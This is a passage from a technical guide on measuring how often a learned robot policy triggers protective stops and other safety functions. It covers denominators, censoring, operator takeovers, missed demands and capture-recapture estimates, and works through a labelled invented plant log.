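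Replaying old recordings against a new field is harder for demands caused by the policy than for those caused by passers-by. The Fraunhofer team needed only people's paths, but replaying policy demands also requires the arm's path. A policy that reacts to what it sees might also have moved differently if the robot had slowed or stopped at another moment. A replay can give a first estimate of how a new field will change the count, but the plant should check that estimate against operation with the new field.

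Other settings have similar effects. To help users find faults, Universal Robots advises them to lower the robot's force limit temporarily and run the production program, so that movements that come close to causing a protective stop do cause one. The count then rises even though the program hasn't changed. Any demand rate should therefore come with the field dimensions, speed and force limits, and restart rule that applied at the time. Safety departments at the companies in the Fraunhofer study were reluctant to change fields that had already passed acceptance testing, since any change requires a new risk assessment. This limited the method's appeal, but leaving a field unchanged helps keep its counts comparable from month to month.

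### Published stop logs

Plants have little public data to compare their own figures with. *UR3 CobotOps* (Tyrovolas, Aliev and colleagues, 2024) contains 7,409 rows of measurements from a small Universal Robots arm, including motor currents, temperatures, joint speeds, protective stops and losses of grip. The dataset is meant for research on fault detection and maintenance. Its description gives no total number of stops, lists no variable for their cause and mentions no learned policy. Someone could use the data to practise merging stops into episodes, but not to estimate how often a policy causes a stop.

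The closest figures to trigger counts for a learned policy come from a simulation. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) ran OpenVLA, an openly available vision-language-action model, on five tasks and built software monitors that read the model's internal activations for signs of impending failure. With undisturbed camera images, the six monitors started between 3.32 and 6.05 warnings per episode on average. Mahato and Ren set the warning thresholds on the same runs, so these figures are only a calibration check. They also count warnings from experimental monitors, not activations of a safety function, so they cannot serve as a demand rate. They do show that a trigger count can depend strongly on the monitor, even with the same model and tasks.

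Neither source is a log of safety stops from a real robot under a learned policy. Companies that operate such robots may well have such logs, and a targeted search might find a public one. Until one is found, a plant has no outside figure for policy demands and has to rely on its own log.

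## Hours at risk and what censoring hides

The rate of policy demands is the 40 demands in the invented log divided by a number of hours, which an analyst can count in several ways. The ten robots had power around the clock for 30 days, a total of 7,200 hours. They were idle, charging or under hand guidance for 5,000 of those hours and stopped for another 200. In the remaining 2,000 hours, the learned policy was moving a robot and could have caused a demand. These are the policy hours, written T.

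| Hours in the denominator | Total | Demands per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Powered on | 7,200 | 5.6 |
| At work or stopped | 2,200 | 18.2 |
| Policy hours | 2,000 | 20 |

Powered-on time is the wrong denominator because it mixes how the policy behaves with how much the plant uses it. Suppose orders fall the next month, and the robots are powered on for as long as before but work only 1,000 policy hours. If the policy again causes 40 demands, the rate per policy hour has doubled to 40 per 1,000, but the rate per powered-on hour is unchanged. Adding a shift would raise the powered-on rate even if the policy behaved exactly as before.

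Nuclear engineers deal with the same problem. Some emergency pumps in nuclear plants run on steam from the reactor, so a demand on them can arise only while there is steam. Analysts therefore count these demands per reactor-critical-year, a year's worth of time in which the reactor sustains a chain reaction. Refuelling time doesn't count, even if the pump was ready throughout.

The count must cover the same hours as the denominator. If someone guiding an arm by hand pushes it into the protective field, the calculation excludes both the stop and the hour. It must also exclude hours when the protective stop was muted, because the log could not have recorded a demand then. If the scanners had been muted for 100 of the 2,000 hours, the rate would be 40 ÷ 1,900, or 21 per 1,000 hours.

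The analyst needs a rule for short pauses, because a learned policy may hold the arm still for a moment while it works on a task. Removing every motionless second gives a policy that pauses often fewer hours and so a higher rate. If 300 of the 2,000 hours were pauses, the rate without them would be 23.5 per 1,000. Counting from the start of a task to its end, minus any stops, is simpler and probably fairer, since an arm holding a part can still drop it. Either rule works if the plant applies it to every version of the policy.

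### Hours, cycles or encounters

A rate per hour is easy to compare with a PFH, and it suits someone who works next to the cell for a whole shift. It also depends on how fast the robot works. If each work cycle in the invented plant takes one minute, the 2,000 policy hours contain 120,000 cycles, and one cycle in 3,000 leads to a demand. If an update shortens the cycle to 40 seconds and changes nothing else, the rate per cycle stays the same, but the rate per hour rises from 20 to 30 per 1,000. The worker sees more stops per shift, even though the policy handles each part as well as before.

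Cycles are therefore the better unit for comparing two policies on the same task, but a poor one when tasks differ in length. Counting encounters between people and the robot is useful when foot traffic varies. At five encounters an hour, the invented month has 10,000 encounters, or one policy demand per 250 encounters. A plant that logs hours, cycles and encounters can convert between them later.

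Robot researchers use other units, which aren't interchangeable with these. *Habilis-β* (2026), which presents a vision-language-action model, describes a test in which the robot repeats one task for a fixed time, typically an hour. An intervention is either a failure to finish a cycle within the time limit or, on real robots, an abort by the operator, such as an emergency stop. Only the aborts are likely to have much to do with safety. The hour is wall-clock time and appears to include resets, so a robot that needs many resets spends less of the hour at risk.

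The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines an intervention rate as the share of time steps in which an intervention is active, averaged over runs. By that measure, one ten-minute stop counts the same as 60 ten-second stops. The rate is useful for estimating lost production, but it can't show how many demands occurred.

### Gaps in the log

Even with the right hours, a log can miss demands because something ended or hid the period in which they might have appeared. Statisticians call this censoring. *The importance of censoring in competing risks analysis of the subdistribution hazard* describes the most common form, right-censoring, in which an event has not happened by a certain time and the case can't be followed after that. For example, if a robot reaches the end of the month without a demand, its next demand will come after the log ends.

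When a log is censored, demands divided by hours is still a sound estimate of the demand rate, provided that the hours stop where the log stops and the censoring is non-informative. Censoring is non-informative if the time at which observation ended is unrelated to what would have happened next, as when a log stops at the end of a calendar month. If a log breaks off because a collision cut the controller's power, the censoring is informative, and the log may lack the demand that led to the collision, which would make the estimated rate too low. It makes sense to treat any log that breaks off in the middle of a task as a possible demand until someone has checked it.

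Overwriting also lowers the estimated rate if the analyst doesn't notice it. Suppose the plant's log could hold only 500 entries and each new entry erased the oldest. The log would lose the first 140 of the month's 640 entries, including perhaps nine of the 40 policy demands. Dividing the remaining 31 by the full 2,000 hours gives 15.5 per 1,000 hours. The analyst should instead count policy hours only from the oldest surviving entry, and exclude that entry from the count because it was used to set the start of the period. If each robot keeps its own log, the start times will differ, and the robots with the most activations will have the shortest records.

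Some systems keep only daily totals. This doesn't bias a plain count of stops, but without times the analyst can't merge repeated triggers into episodes. A plant whose 180 stops in a month came from 120 episodes would have to report 180, which is 50% too high. The analyst also can't tell which stops the policy caused, unless video survives. If a policy update goes live at noon, that day's total can't be split between the old and new versions.

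A system that records only whether a robot stopped at all on a given day has the opposite bias, because two episodes on one day count as one. The invented month has 300 robot-days and 120 episodes, an average of 0.4 per robot-day. If episodes follow a Poisson process and all days are equally busy, about 99 robot-days will contain at least one. An analyst can undo the loss with

average per day = −ln(1 − share of days with a stop),

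which turns 99 days out of 300 back into 0.4. Real days are not equally busy, and the correction then falls somewhat short.

### Dead time

While a robot stands stopped, its policy can't cause another demand. Physicists have the same trouble with radiation detectors, which register nothing for a moment after each particle, and they call that moment dead time. Leaving it in the denominator makes the rate too low. If N demands occur in H hours, of which D are dead time, then

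λ = N ÷ (H − D).

An analyst who starts from an uncorrected rate r = N ÷ H can use the equivalent form

λ = r ÷ (1 − r·d),

where d is the dead time per counted demand, D ÷ N. In the invented log, H is 2,200 hours, D is 200 and r is 0.0182 per hour. The dead time per counted demand is five hours, which looks absurd for a protective stop. It is that long because all stopped time counts, including stops for passers-by and long waits for a repair, while N includes only the 40 policy demands. The formula gives 0.02 per hour, or 20 per 1,000.

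The correction is unnecessary if the hours already exclude stopped time, as the 2,000 policy hours do. Applying it to them gives 22 per 1,000, which is too high by a ninth. This mistake is easy to make when one person prepares the hours and another computes the rate.

The 30-second merging gap also adds dead time, but for 180 stops this is at most 1.5 hours, which the plant can ignore.

### When an operator steps in first

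Suppose the operators in the invented plant took over from the policy ten times during the month, each time before any safety function acted. Each takeover ended a period in which a demand might have occurred. Statisticians would call the takeover a competing event, because it prevents the event the log is meant to record.

This censoring is informative because operators take over when an arm seems to be heading somewhere it shouldn't. The hours they cut short are therefore the ones in which a demand was most likely. An analyst who treats takeovers as unrelated to risk, like the end of the month, will underestimate the rate at which the policy would cause demands on its own.

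The size of the bias has limits. If none of the ten takeovers prevented a demand, the rate is 40 ÷ 2,000, or 20 per 1,000 hours. If every one did, it is 50 ÷ 2,000, or 25 per 1,000. In general, with I interventions,

N ÷ T ≤ λ ≤ (N + I) ÷ T.

The upper limit assumes that each takeover prevented at most one demand episode and that the log contains every takeover. Some takeovers may be missed, because an operator who just pauses the program may leave an entry that looks like an ordinary break. The range also covers only uncertainty about the takeovers, and both ends are estimates from a single month.

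In general, the log can't show where in this range the true rate lies. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) explains why, with the example of a crew that services a machine before it breaks. For each period of operation, the record contains either the time of a failure or the time of the service that prevented one, never both. Analysts usually make the problem solvable by assuming that the two times are independent. The review calls this assumption unreasonable for a maintenance crew, who probably know something about the machine's condition. Without some other assumption, no amount of such data can show how often the machine would fail if nobody serviced it.

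The invented log has the same problem. Suppose its 50 events (40 demands and ten takeovers) came at random, on average 40 policy hours apart. Demands may arrive at 20 per 1,000 hours, with operators taking over at moments unrelated to them. Or demands may be due at 25 per 1,000 hours, with operators preventing one in five by taking over at the last moment. Both explanations predict the same mixture of events with the same spacing, so a longer log of the same kind would not show which is right.

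The second explanation is a simple case of what the review calls random signs censoring. The machine gives some warning before it fails, and the crew notices the warning with a probability that doesn't depend on how long the machine has been running. Under that assumption, the failures that occurred are a fair sample of all that would have occurred, and the underlying rate can be worked out. In the related repair alert model, the crew's alertness can vary over time. To apply random signs censoring to a robot cell, an analyst would have to argue that operators notice a coming demand equally well early and late in a run, which is doubtful if the run ends late in a night shift.

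Experiments on when people take over suggest that the true value is below the upper limit. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot while it learned three manipulation tasks, for 24 runs in all. The researchers scored each moment by how promising the robot's situation was for completing the task. The robot's latest action was about equally good whether or not the person took over, but people tended to step in after progress had stalled or reversed. A stalled robot isn't necessarily about to move into a protective field, so some of these takeovers would have prevented only a delay. However, nobody can get hurt in a simulation, and people standing beside a real arm may react to other things.

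The supervisor's experience also matters. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), a study of robots exploring an area, novices waited for clear signs, such as a stopped robot, before stepping in. Experts left the robot alone for longer and stepped in when they detected inefficiency or failure. One participant with intermediate experience let a robot sit against a wall for 10 to 20 seconds to see if it would free itself. If the invented plant replaced its operators, the number of logged demands could change while the policy stayed the same.

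In the invented plant, 20 per 1,000 is still a valid rate of policy demands with these operators watching. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* explains that an analyst may treat a competing event as independent censoring when estimating the rate at which the other event occurs, but that the result doesn't show what would happen without the competing event. A manager who plans to run the cells unattended therefore needs the whole range up to 25.

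### When slowing down prevents a stop

The warning field can hide demands on the protective stop in much the same way. When the arm slows for someone, that person has more time to notice it and step back, and the policy may finish its movement before anything reaches the protective field. The log then shows a speed reduction but no stop, although there might have been one if the arm had kept its speed.

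The logged rate of protective stops is the right one for judging how often the plant needs the stop, because the plant normally runs with a warning field that slows the robot first. The rate is too low for judging the policy itself, because the slowdown has corrected some of the policy's movements. A wider warning field would lower the rate further, even if the policy were no better.

The method used for the operators is little help here. If all 400 speed reductions had prevented a policy demand, the upper limit would be 440 ÷ 2,000, or 220 per 1,000 hours, eleven times the lower one. That is far too high, because many of the speed reductions were for people walking past and some led to a stop anyway. A tighter limit would require the engineers to merge and attribute the speed reductions as they did the stops. Without that, the plant can still report the rate of speed reductions beside the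 stop rate. If speed reductions per policy hour go up while stops stay level, the warning field may be preventing stops that a change in the policy would otherwise have caused.

### What would have happened without the stop

A protective stop also censors what would have happened without it. The arm might have hit someone, or it might have turned back a centimetre later. The log entry is the same in both cases, so 40 policy demands do not mean 40 averted injuries. Finding out how many stops prevented harm would require running the same month again without the stops.

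Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, tested a vision-language-action policy called π0.5 in a simulator on three tasks: opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting a wine bottle on a rack. They ran each task from ten starting positions with each of six faults, for 180 runs. Three faults rotated the policy's movement commands by 90, 137 or 180 degrees. A fourth combined the 90-degree rotation with an actuator that ignored small commands, and the other two pushed the hand with a constant force of 10 or 25 newtons. They counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace within 15 seconds.

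A software monitor tracked a learned score that should not rise, on average, while the robot behaves as it did in training. When enough evidence accumulated that the score was rising, the monitor raised an alarm, which set the motion command to zero and locked the joint brakes. Cao and colleagues ran every case with and without this stop, using the same starting position and random seed, so that only the stop differed.

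The arm left the workspace in 83 of the 180 faulty runs without the stop and in 19 with it. In one run with the wine bottle, the alarm came 2.6 seconds before the arm would have left.

The stop therefore prevented 64 exits. But the alarm went off in 137 of the faulty runs (76%), so fewer than half of the alarms prevented an exit. Some of the other 73 arms might have left the workspace after the 15 seconds, but counting every alarm as a prevented exit would still have overstated the benefit by a factor of two. The alarms also didn't cover every exit, because in some runs the arm left the workspace in less than two seconds, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence.

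With the same policy and faults, the number of prevented exits depended heavily on the alarm threshold. The results above come from a setting that favours early alarms. Despite the stop, 40 runs left the workspace with a constant threshold, and 65 did with a threshold that required stronger evidence early in the run.

The experiment can't supply a ratio for a real plant because the faults were deliberate and severe, and the policy completed only 12 of the 180 tasks even without the stop. The monitor also read the exact positions of objects from the simulator, which a scanner can't do. Leaving a box would cause an injury only if someone were in the way. The design does carry over, with pairs of runs that are identical up to the moment of the stop.

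### Simulating what an intervention prevented

Real operation has no such pairs, but a simulation can sometimes supply the missing half. The robotaxi company Waymo did this for human takeovers. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel. For each takeover, Waymo started a simulation from the car's recorded position and speed and let the software version in use at the time keep driving for a few seconds, using the recorded sensor data.

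They then checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded path of any other road user. An overlap alone doesn't show that there would have been a collision. For example, the software might slow for a pedestrian on the pavement, while the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and takes over to keep up speed. In the simulation the car slows down, and the recorded car behind drives into it because it never had a reason to brake, though a real driver would probably have braked. When paths overlapped, Schwall and colleagues therefore replaced the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how people react to avoid a collision.

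More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, but the rest led to 27, which the operators had presumably prevented. Adding these to the 20 actual contacts raised the rate from 3.3 to 7.7 per million miles, so a log of actual contacts alone would have missed more than half of the total. Two of the actual contacts would also have been somewhat worse without the takeover.

These figures depend on the model of human reactions, which produced only one response to each situation, although real drivers vary. In one simulated head-on collision, the result depended on assuming that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. Schwall and colleagues, who worked for Waymo, called such simulations "informative, but not definitive". Waymo likewise held in a companion paper, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), that neither simulation nor real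 driving alone was enough to decide whether a car was ready.

More recent simulators can generate video of what might happen next, but they are biased toward futures without collisions. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two existing models, Vista and GEM, on footage that ended half a second before a real collision. Only 9% and 12% of their generated futures contained a collision. An analyst who used them to replay takeovers would conclude that the operators had prevented very few collisions. A new model trained on accident videos produced a collision in 86% of futures for such scenes.

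The new model also produced collisions in 8% of futures for similar footage in which none occurred. If real collisions were as rare as in Waymo's data, these false collisions would far outnumber the true ones. Among 1,000 takeovers of which one had prevented a collision, the model would generate on average about one true collision and 80 false ones. On a second set of ordinary driving clips, its false rate was at most 1%, which would still mean up to ten false collisions for each true one.

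The odds are better for the invented plant, because demands are much more common than collisions and there are only ten takeovers to examine. The engineers could rebuild each takeover in a simulator and let the same version of the policy continue for a few seconds. They would need to generate new camera images as the arm moved, since the recorded ones show what happened after the operator took over. If the policy's actions are partly random, they should replay each takeover several times, say 20, calculate the share of its replays that end in a demand, and add up the ten shares. A total of three, added to the 40 logged demands, would give 43 demands in 2,000 hours, or 21.5 per 1,000 hours. Before relying on that figure, they should also replay some of the logged demands and some uneventful minutes, to see how often the simulator misses a real demand or produces one that didn't happen.

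## Demands the safety function missed

The 40 policy demands in the invented log are the ones to which the protective stop responded. A demand that it failed to answer left no entry, so the policy may have caused more than 40. The fraction of true demands that go missing in this way is the miss share, m. If the plant knew m, it could correct the rate in one step:

λ = logged rate ÷ (1 − m).

At a logged rate of 20 activations per 1,000 policy hours, a miss share m of 0.2 would mean a true demand rate of 25 per 1,000 hours. But a log of responses contains little or no information about m, and collecting more months of logs doesn't help.

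### Why a longer log does not help

The argument has three premises.

1. Demands arrive as a Poisson process with rate λ.
2. The safety function misses each demand with probability m, whatever the time and whatever happened to the other demands.
3. The log contains every demand to which the function responded, and no others.

*Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) shows that if the true number of events follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and each event is recorded with probability p, the recorded number follows a Poisson distribution with mean λp. Here p is 1 − m, so the logged demands are a Poisson process with rate λ(1 − m).

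An analyst can estimate only the rate of recorded demands from the log, because the probability of every count and every gap between records depends on that rate alone. Suppose one policy causes 20 demands per 1,000 hours and its stop misses none, while another causes 40 and its stop misses half. Both average 20 recorded demands per 1,000 hours, so any given log is equally probable under either. A year of data would make the estimate of 20 more precise, but the analyst would still have no grounds for choosing between the two explanations.

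Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a plant is from museum specimens and chance sightings. *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* (Fithian, Elith and colleagues, 2014) compares a forest with another that has twice as many trees, each half as likely to be recorded. Records from the two forests look the same, however many there are. Some models still return an estimate of abundance, but it equals the number of records, which is right only if no tree was overlooked. An analyst who reports 20 demands per 1,000 hours without comment likewise assumes that the scanner missed none.

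Comparing two robots is safer than estimating an absolute rate, because if m is the same for both, the ratio of their logged rates equals the ratio of their true rates. But m can vary with the same conditions that affect the policy. In Fithian's data on eucalypts in southeastern Australia, the estimated chance of a tree being on record ranged from about 3 in 1,000 near Sydney to 3 in 10 million in rugged inland areas. Most people there live near the coast, where the climate also differs, so the records alone could hardly separate the effect of climate from that of having more observers. Glossy black parts might cause a similar problem in a robot cell if they reflect too little light for the scanner to detect and also cause errors in the policy's vision.

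### Failed hardware

Hardware failures hardly change the average rate. A PFD of 10⁻³ lowers it by 0.1%, from 40 demands to 39.96. But the misses come in long runs, as with the hidden failures described earlier. With yearly proof tests, that PFD corresponds to one dangerous failure per robot in 500 years. If the failure stays hidden for the average six months, a stop that receives four policy demands a month misses about 24 in a row, while the stops on the other nine robots miss none.

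Misses that cluster like this break the second premise, so a sudden gap in the log may reveal the fault. Policy demands alone are too rare for this. A robot that averages four a month has a 1.8% chance of a month with none, and the chance that at least one of ten healthy robots has such a month is 17%. Counting every episode, including those caused by passers-by and sensor errors, works far better because each robot averages 12 a month. A robot with a working scanner would then have a month with no episodes about six times in a million. People who walk past the cell also test the scanner, but only in the places where they walk.

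Proof tests can find faults that give no such sign. The 2003 text of IEC 61511-1 requires a written test procedure for each function, covering everything from the sensor to the final valve or motor. The records must include the date and the results, such as the condition of the equipment "as found" and "as left". The as-found condition matters in a robot cell too, because a technician who wipes the scanner's window before testing it may fix the fault and remove the evidence that the scanner was missing demands.

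A failed test also helps to date the fault. Suppose a test on day 30 finds one robot's scanner dead, and its last logged activation was on day 18. The fault began in those 12 days, during which the robot worked about 80 policy hours. The plant can report the demand rate both with and without those hours. Including them gives 40 demands in 2,000 hours, or 20 per 1,000 hours, which is too low if the scanner was dead for part of that time. Excluding them gives 40 in 1,920, or 20.8 per 1,000 hours, which is too high if the scanner was still working for part of it.

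### Events the function cannot detect

A scanner that works perfectly can still miss a demand it wasn't designed to detect. A typical safety scanner monitors one horizontal plane near the floor. If the policy swings a part at chest height towards someone leaning over the edge of the field, nothing new crosses that plane, so the scanner logs nothing. It also logs nothing if the policy drops a casting on a foot just outside the field, or reaches through a section that the plant has muted to let pallets pass. The PFD doesn't cover these cases, because the function is doing what its specification requires. Depending on the task, they could be a large share of the policy's errors.

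An event the scanner was never meant to detect still counts as a demand when judging the policy, though it is fair to exclude it when assessing the scanner's reliability. A person about to be hit at chest height needs a safety function to act, even if the cell has no suitable one. To judge the policy, the plant's engineers should therefore list the hazardous events first and then check which of them the scanner can detect.

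There is some evidence that learned policies often do physical harm that the usual measures miss. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored simulated runs of 24 vision-language-action policies against eight limits, including limits on contact force (200 newtons), movement of uninvolved objects (5 mm) and tilt of a carried object (15 degrees). A limit applies only if the task can be done within it, so a policy may tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack. The runs came from LIBERO (tabletop tasks) and RoboCasa-365 (kitchen tasks), which normally record only whether the robot completed the task.

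On the tabletop tasks, 15 policies succeeded more than 90% of the time, yet each broke at least one limit in 18% to 28% of its runs. In the kitchen, each policy broke a limit in 38% to 56% of its successful runs. The policy with the highest success rate there, 82%, ranked sixth of nine on safety.

The size of these shares depends on where the force limit is, as the averages over all policies show.

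| Force limit | Successful tabletop runs that broke a limit | Successful kitchen runs that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 N | 37% | 71% |
| 200 N | 20% | 46% |
| 500 N | 11% | 26% |

Some of the tasks may also contribute to the violations. In one, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run of every policy broke a limit, which suggests that the task is very hard to complete without doing so. The simulator also only approximates contact forces. In a small trial on a real arm, the researchers judged two of the eight limits from video and still found violations in 4 of 26 successful runs.

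These figures show how much can go wrong within the arm's normal workspace, but none of them is a miss share, because the simulations contained no people and no safety function. A floor-level scanner would probably detect very little of it. A force limit in the robot's own controller might catch the hard contacts, but these are very short. In a typical tabletop run that exceeded the force limit, the force stayed above it for at most one control step of 50 milliseconds at a time. A status stream that updates ten times a second would miss about half of these peaks, unless the controller also logged the event.

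Fan and colleagues then used their safety scores to retrain one policy on a set of tabletop tasks. The share of runs that broke a limit fell from 15% to 9% on average, while the success rate stayed near 99%. Plant staff who tracked only task success and scanner stops might not have noticed this drop, or an equally large increase.

### Responses that are late or don't help

A late response usually leaves a log entry, so it doesn't lower the logged demand rate, but it is a mistake to read that entry as a success. In the earlier example of a field 1.744 m deep, the safety system reacted in 0.2 seconds and the arm moved at up to 1.76 m/s. If the system really takes 0.3 seconds, an arm at that speed and a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s come 34 cm closer together in the extra tenth of a second. The field is then too small by that much, but the log shows an ordinary protective stop.

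An analyst can find late responses by measuring how long the arm takes to come to rest after something enters the field. At full speed, this should be about 0.55 seconds. A delay of a tenth of a second is hard to detect in a status stream with ten updates a second, so this check needs faster data or a separate measurement.

Even a stop that begins on time can end in a fall or collision. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, explain that a humanoid can't stop by cutting its power, because it would fall over. It has to switch to another controller that brings it to a stable stance. They define, for each state of the robot, the probability that this controller reaches such a stance in time without a fall or forbidden collision.

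Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained a stopping controller for one such robot, the Unitree G1. In simulation it succeeded in 96.4% of about 180,000 stops from postures and speeds taken from human motion recordings. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s and fell between 2 and 3 m/s. They then triggered stops on the real robot at risky moments in five recorded motions, 30 times each. Three stops failed in the easiest motion and 28 in the hardest. Nobody had logged the robot's pose, so Long and colleagues inferred the falls from their own predictors' output. An activation log would contain 30 entries for the hardest motion and no record of the 28 failures, so a plant with humanoids should log the outcome of every stop separately.

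### Counting with a second observer

A second source of data, such as video, can help estimate how many demands are missing from the log. The usual method is capture–recapture, which ecologists developed to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and fish again. If a tenth of the second catch carries a mark, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population.

Suppose reviewers in the invented plant watch video of all 2,000 policy hours without looking at the log. They find 36 policy demands, and 32 of these are also among the scanner's 40.

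| | Reviewers found it | Reviewers didn't find it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner recorded it | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Scanner didn't record it | 4 | unknown | unknown |
| Total | 36 | unknown | unknown |

The scanner recorded 32 of the reviewers' 36 demands, or 89%. If it also recorded 89% of those that the reviewers overlooked, then its 40 entries are 89% of the total, which must be 45. The Lincoln–Petersen formula gives the same result directly. With A demands on the first list, B on the second and C on both,

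N = A × B ÷ C = 40 × 36 ÷ 32 = 45.

Chapman's version reduces the bias that arises with small counts, and still works when the lists have nothing in common:

N = (A + 1)(B + 1) ÷ (C + 1) − 1 = 41 × 37 ÷ 33 − 1 = 44.97.

The scanner therefore missed about five demands, four that the reviewers found and one that neither detected. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines*, which estimated how many deaths were missing from both official and church records, gives the formula for estimating the demands that neither detected. Multiplying the number found only by the scanner by the number found only by the reviewers, then dividing by the number found by both, gives 8 × 4 ÷ 32 = 1. The scanner therefore missed 5 of 45 demands, or 11%, and the estimated demand rate rises from 20 to 22.5 per 1,000 hours.

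This correction depends on only four misses among 36 demands, so the 95% confidence interval for the miss share runs from 3% to 26%, even if every assumption of the method holds.

Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, give three common assumptions of capture-recapture, which are that the lists are independent, that the population doesn't change between them, and that every member is equally likely to appear on a given list. The second is easy to satisfy here if the reviewers and the scanner cover the same hours. The other two are doubtful, because a slow swing into the middle of the field is easier to detect than a brief one at its edge.

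The plant also has to match the lists correctly. If the engineers fail to match two shared demands because the clocks disagree, C falls to 30 and the estimate rises to 48. If one of the reviewers' four extra demands was a harmless movement just outside the field, B falls to 35 and the estimate to about 44.

Watching 2,000 hours of video is expensive, so a plant may prefer to review a sample of the hours, which it should choose at random. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) explains why with the example of a community where some residents volunteer for testing and their results form the first list. The volunteers don't represent everyone, but the Lincoln–Petersen and Chapman formulas are valid if the second list comes from a random sample drawn without regard to who volunteered. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case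 counts in a finite population setting* (2025) extends this design to a first list that records only positive results, as an activation log does.

Random sampling ensures that the choice of hours doesn't depend on the log, but a reviewer watching the right hour in a robot cell may still be unable to see the event. A small sample also contains few misses. If the scanner missed five demands in 2,000 hours, a random 200 hours would contain half of one on average. Reviewing only the hours around scanner entries would take less time, but reviewers would find hardly any demands that the scanner had missed.

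### When both observers fail together

Two observers rarely fail independently. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) examines this problem for neural networks that process the same scene. If two networks each fail 10% of the time, both fail 1% of the time if their failures are independent, but 5.5% of the time if their failures have a correlation of 0.5.

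Capture–recapture gives too low an estimate when both detection methods tend to miss the same demands. Suppose the policy caused 60 demands in the invented month. Forty happened in clear view, where the scanner records 95% and the reviewers find 85%. The other 20 happened behind a stack of pallets that blocks both the laser and the camera, so each detects only 10%.

| | True demands | Scanner | Reviewers | Both (on average) |
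|---|---|---|---|---|
| In clear view | 40 | 38 | 34 | 32.3 |
| Behind the pallets | 20 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 36 | 32.5 |

The totals are almost identical to those in the invented log, and the Lincoln–Petersen formula gives 44 demands instead of 60. The true share of missed demands is 33%, three times the estimate. The formula goes wrong because it estimates the scanner's detection rate from the demands that the reviewers found, and nearly all of those happened in clear view.

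Chao's lower bound is an alternative that is less sensitive to such dependence. *Laboratory capacity of Greek hospitals for diagnosis of salmonellosis* used it alongside Chapman's formula to estimate unreported infections. For two lists, the bound equals (A + B)² ÷ 4C, which gives 45.1 for the invented log and 44.4 for the pallet example. The second figure is below the true number, but it barely differs from the ordinary estimate and does not reveal the roughly 16 demands still missing.

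A sensitivity check is more useful. It replaces the assumption of independence with a range of odds ratios, which measure how strongly detection by one observer is associated with detection by the other. In the invented log, the scanner's odds of recording a demand that the reviewers found are 32 to 4, or 8 to 1. An odds ratio of 4 means that its odds are a quarter of that, 2 to 1, for demands the reviewers overlooked. Since it recorded eight of those, it would have missed four more. For any odds ratio, the number of demands that neither detected is that ratio times 8 × 4 ÷ 32, which equals 1, so the total is 44 plus the odds ratio.

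| Odds ratio | True demands | Miss share | Demands per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 45 | 11% | 22.5 |
| 2 | 46 | 13% | 23 |
| 4 | 48 | 17% | 24 |
| 8 | 52 | 23% | 26 |
| 16 | 60 | 33% | 30 |

The two lists can't show which row is right. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers state a range they can defend for the odds ratio and report the resulting range for the total. If the plant's engineers can argue that the odds ratio is at most 8, they can report between 45 and 52 demands, before allowing for chance. If they can't defend any limit on the odds ratio, they can't set an upper limit on the total either. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) reports a similar check on two lists, in which stronger dependence still left the estimates within a factor of ten of the original, but a robot plant would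 need a much narrower range.

A third observer would help, because checking whether a set of sources is independent always requires at least one more source, according to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*. The best candidate is one that fails for different reasons from the first two. For instance, the arm's recorded joint positions show where the arm was regardless of pallets, dust or lighting. They suit a demand such as the arm leaving its permitted zone, but not one that depends on where people were. Two sources that share a cause of failure should count as one. The Bohol study did this when it combined two sets of official records that depended heavily on each other before comparing them with the church's records.

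### Staged intrusions and injury reports

The plant can also create demands on purpose and count how many the scanner misses. This avoids the problem of dependent observers, because the testers know about every demand in advance. If the scanner responds to all 300 staged intrusions, the 95% upper confidence bound on m is the value at which 300 successes in a row would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − m)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives m = 0.01.

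If the scanner succeeds in all 300 trials, its miss share is at most about 1%, but only for situations like those in the trials. If a tenth of real demands involve loads above the scan plane and no trial did, the scanner might miss all of them. The overall miss share could then be as high as about 0.9 × 1% + 10%, or 11%. Dividing the 300 trials equally among five types of event would test a wider range of situations, but 60 successes per type would loosen the upper bound for each type to about 5%.

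The trials also have to be reasonably independent. Pushing the same rod into the same corner 300 times in one afternoon provides little evidence about how well the scanner works in other corners or on other days. It makes sense to spread the trials over robots, shifts and weeks, and to vary the height and speed of the intrusion. It also makes sense to mark every trial in the log so that nobody counts it as a real demand.

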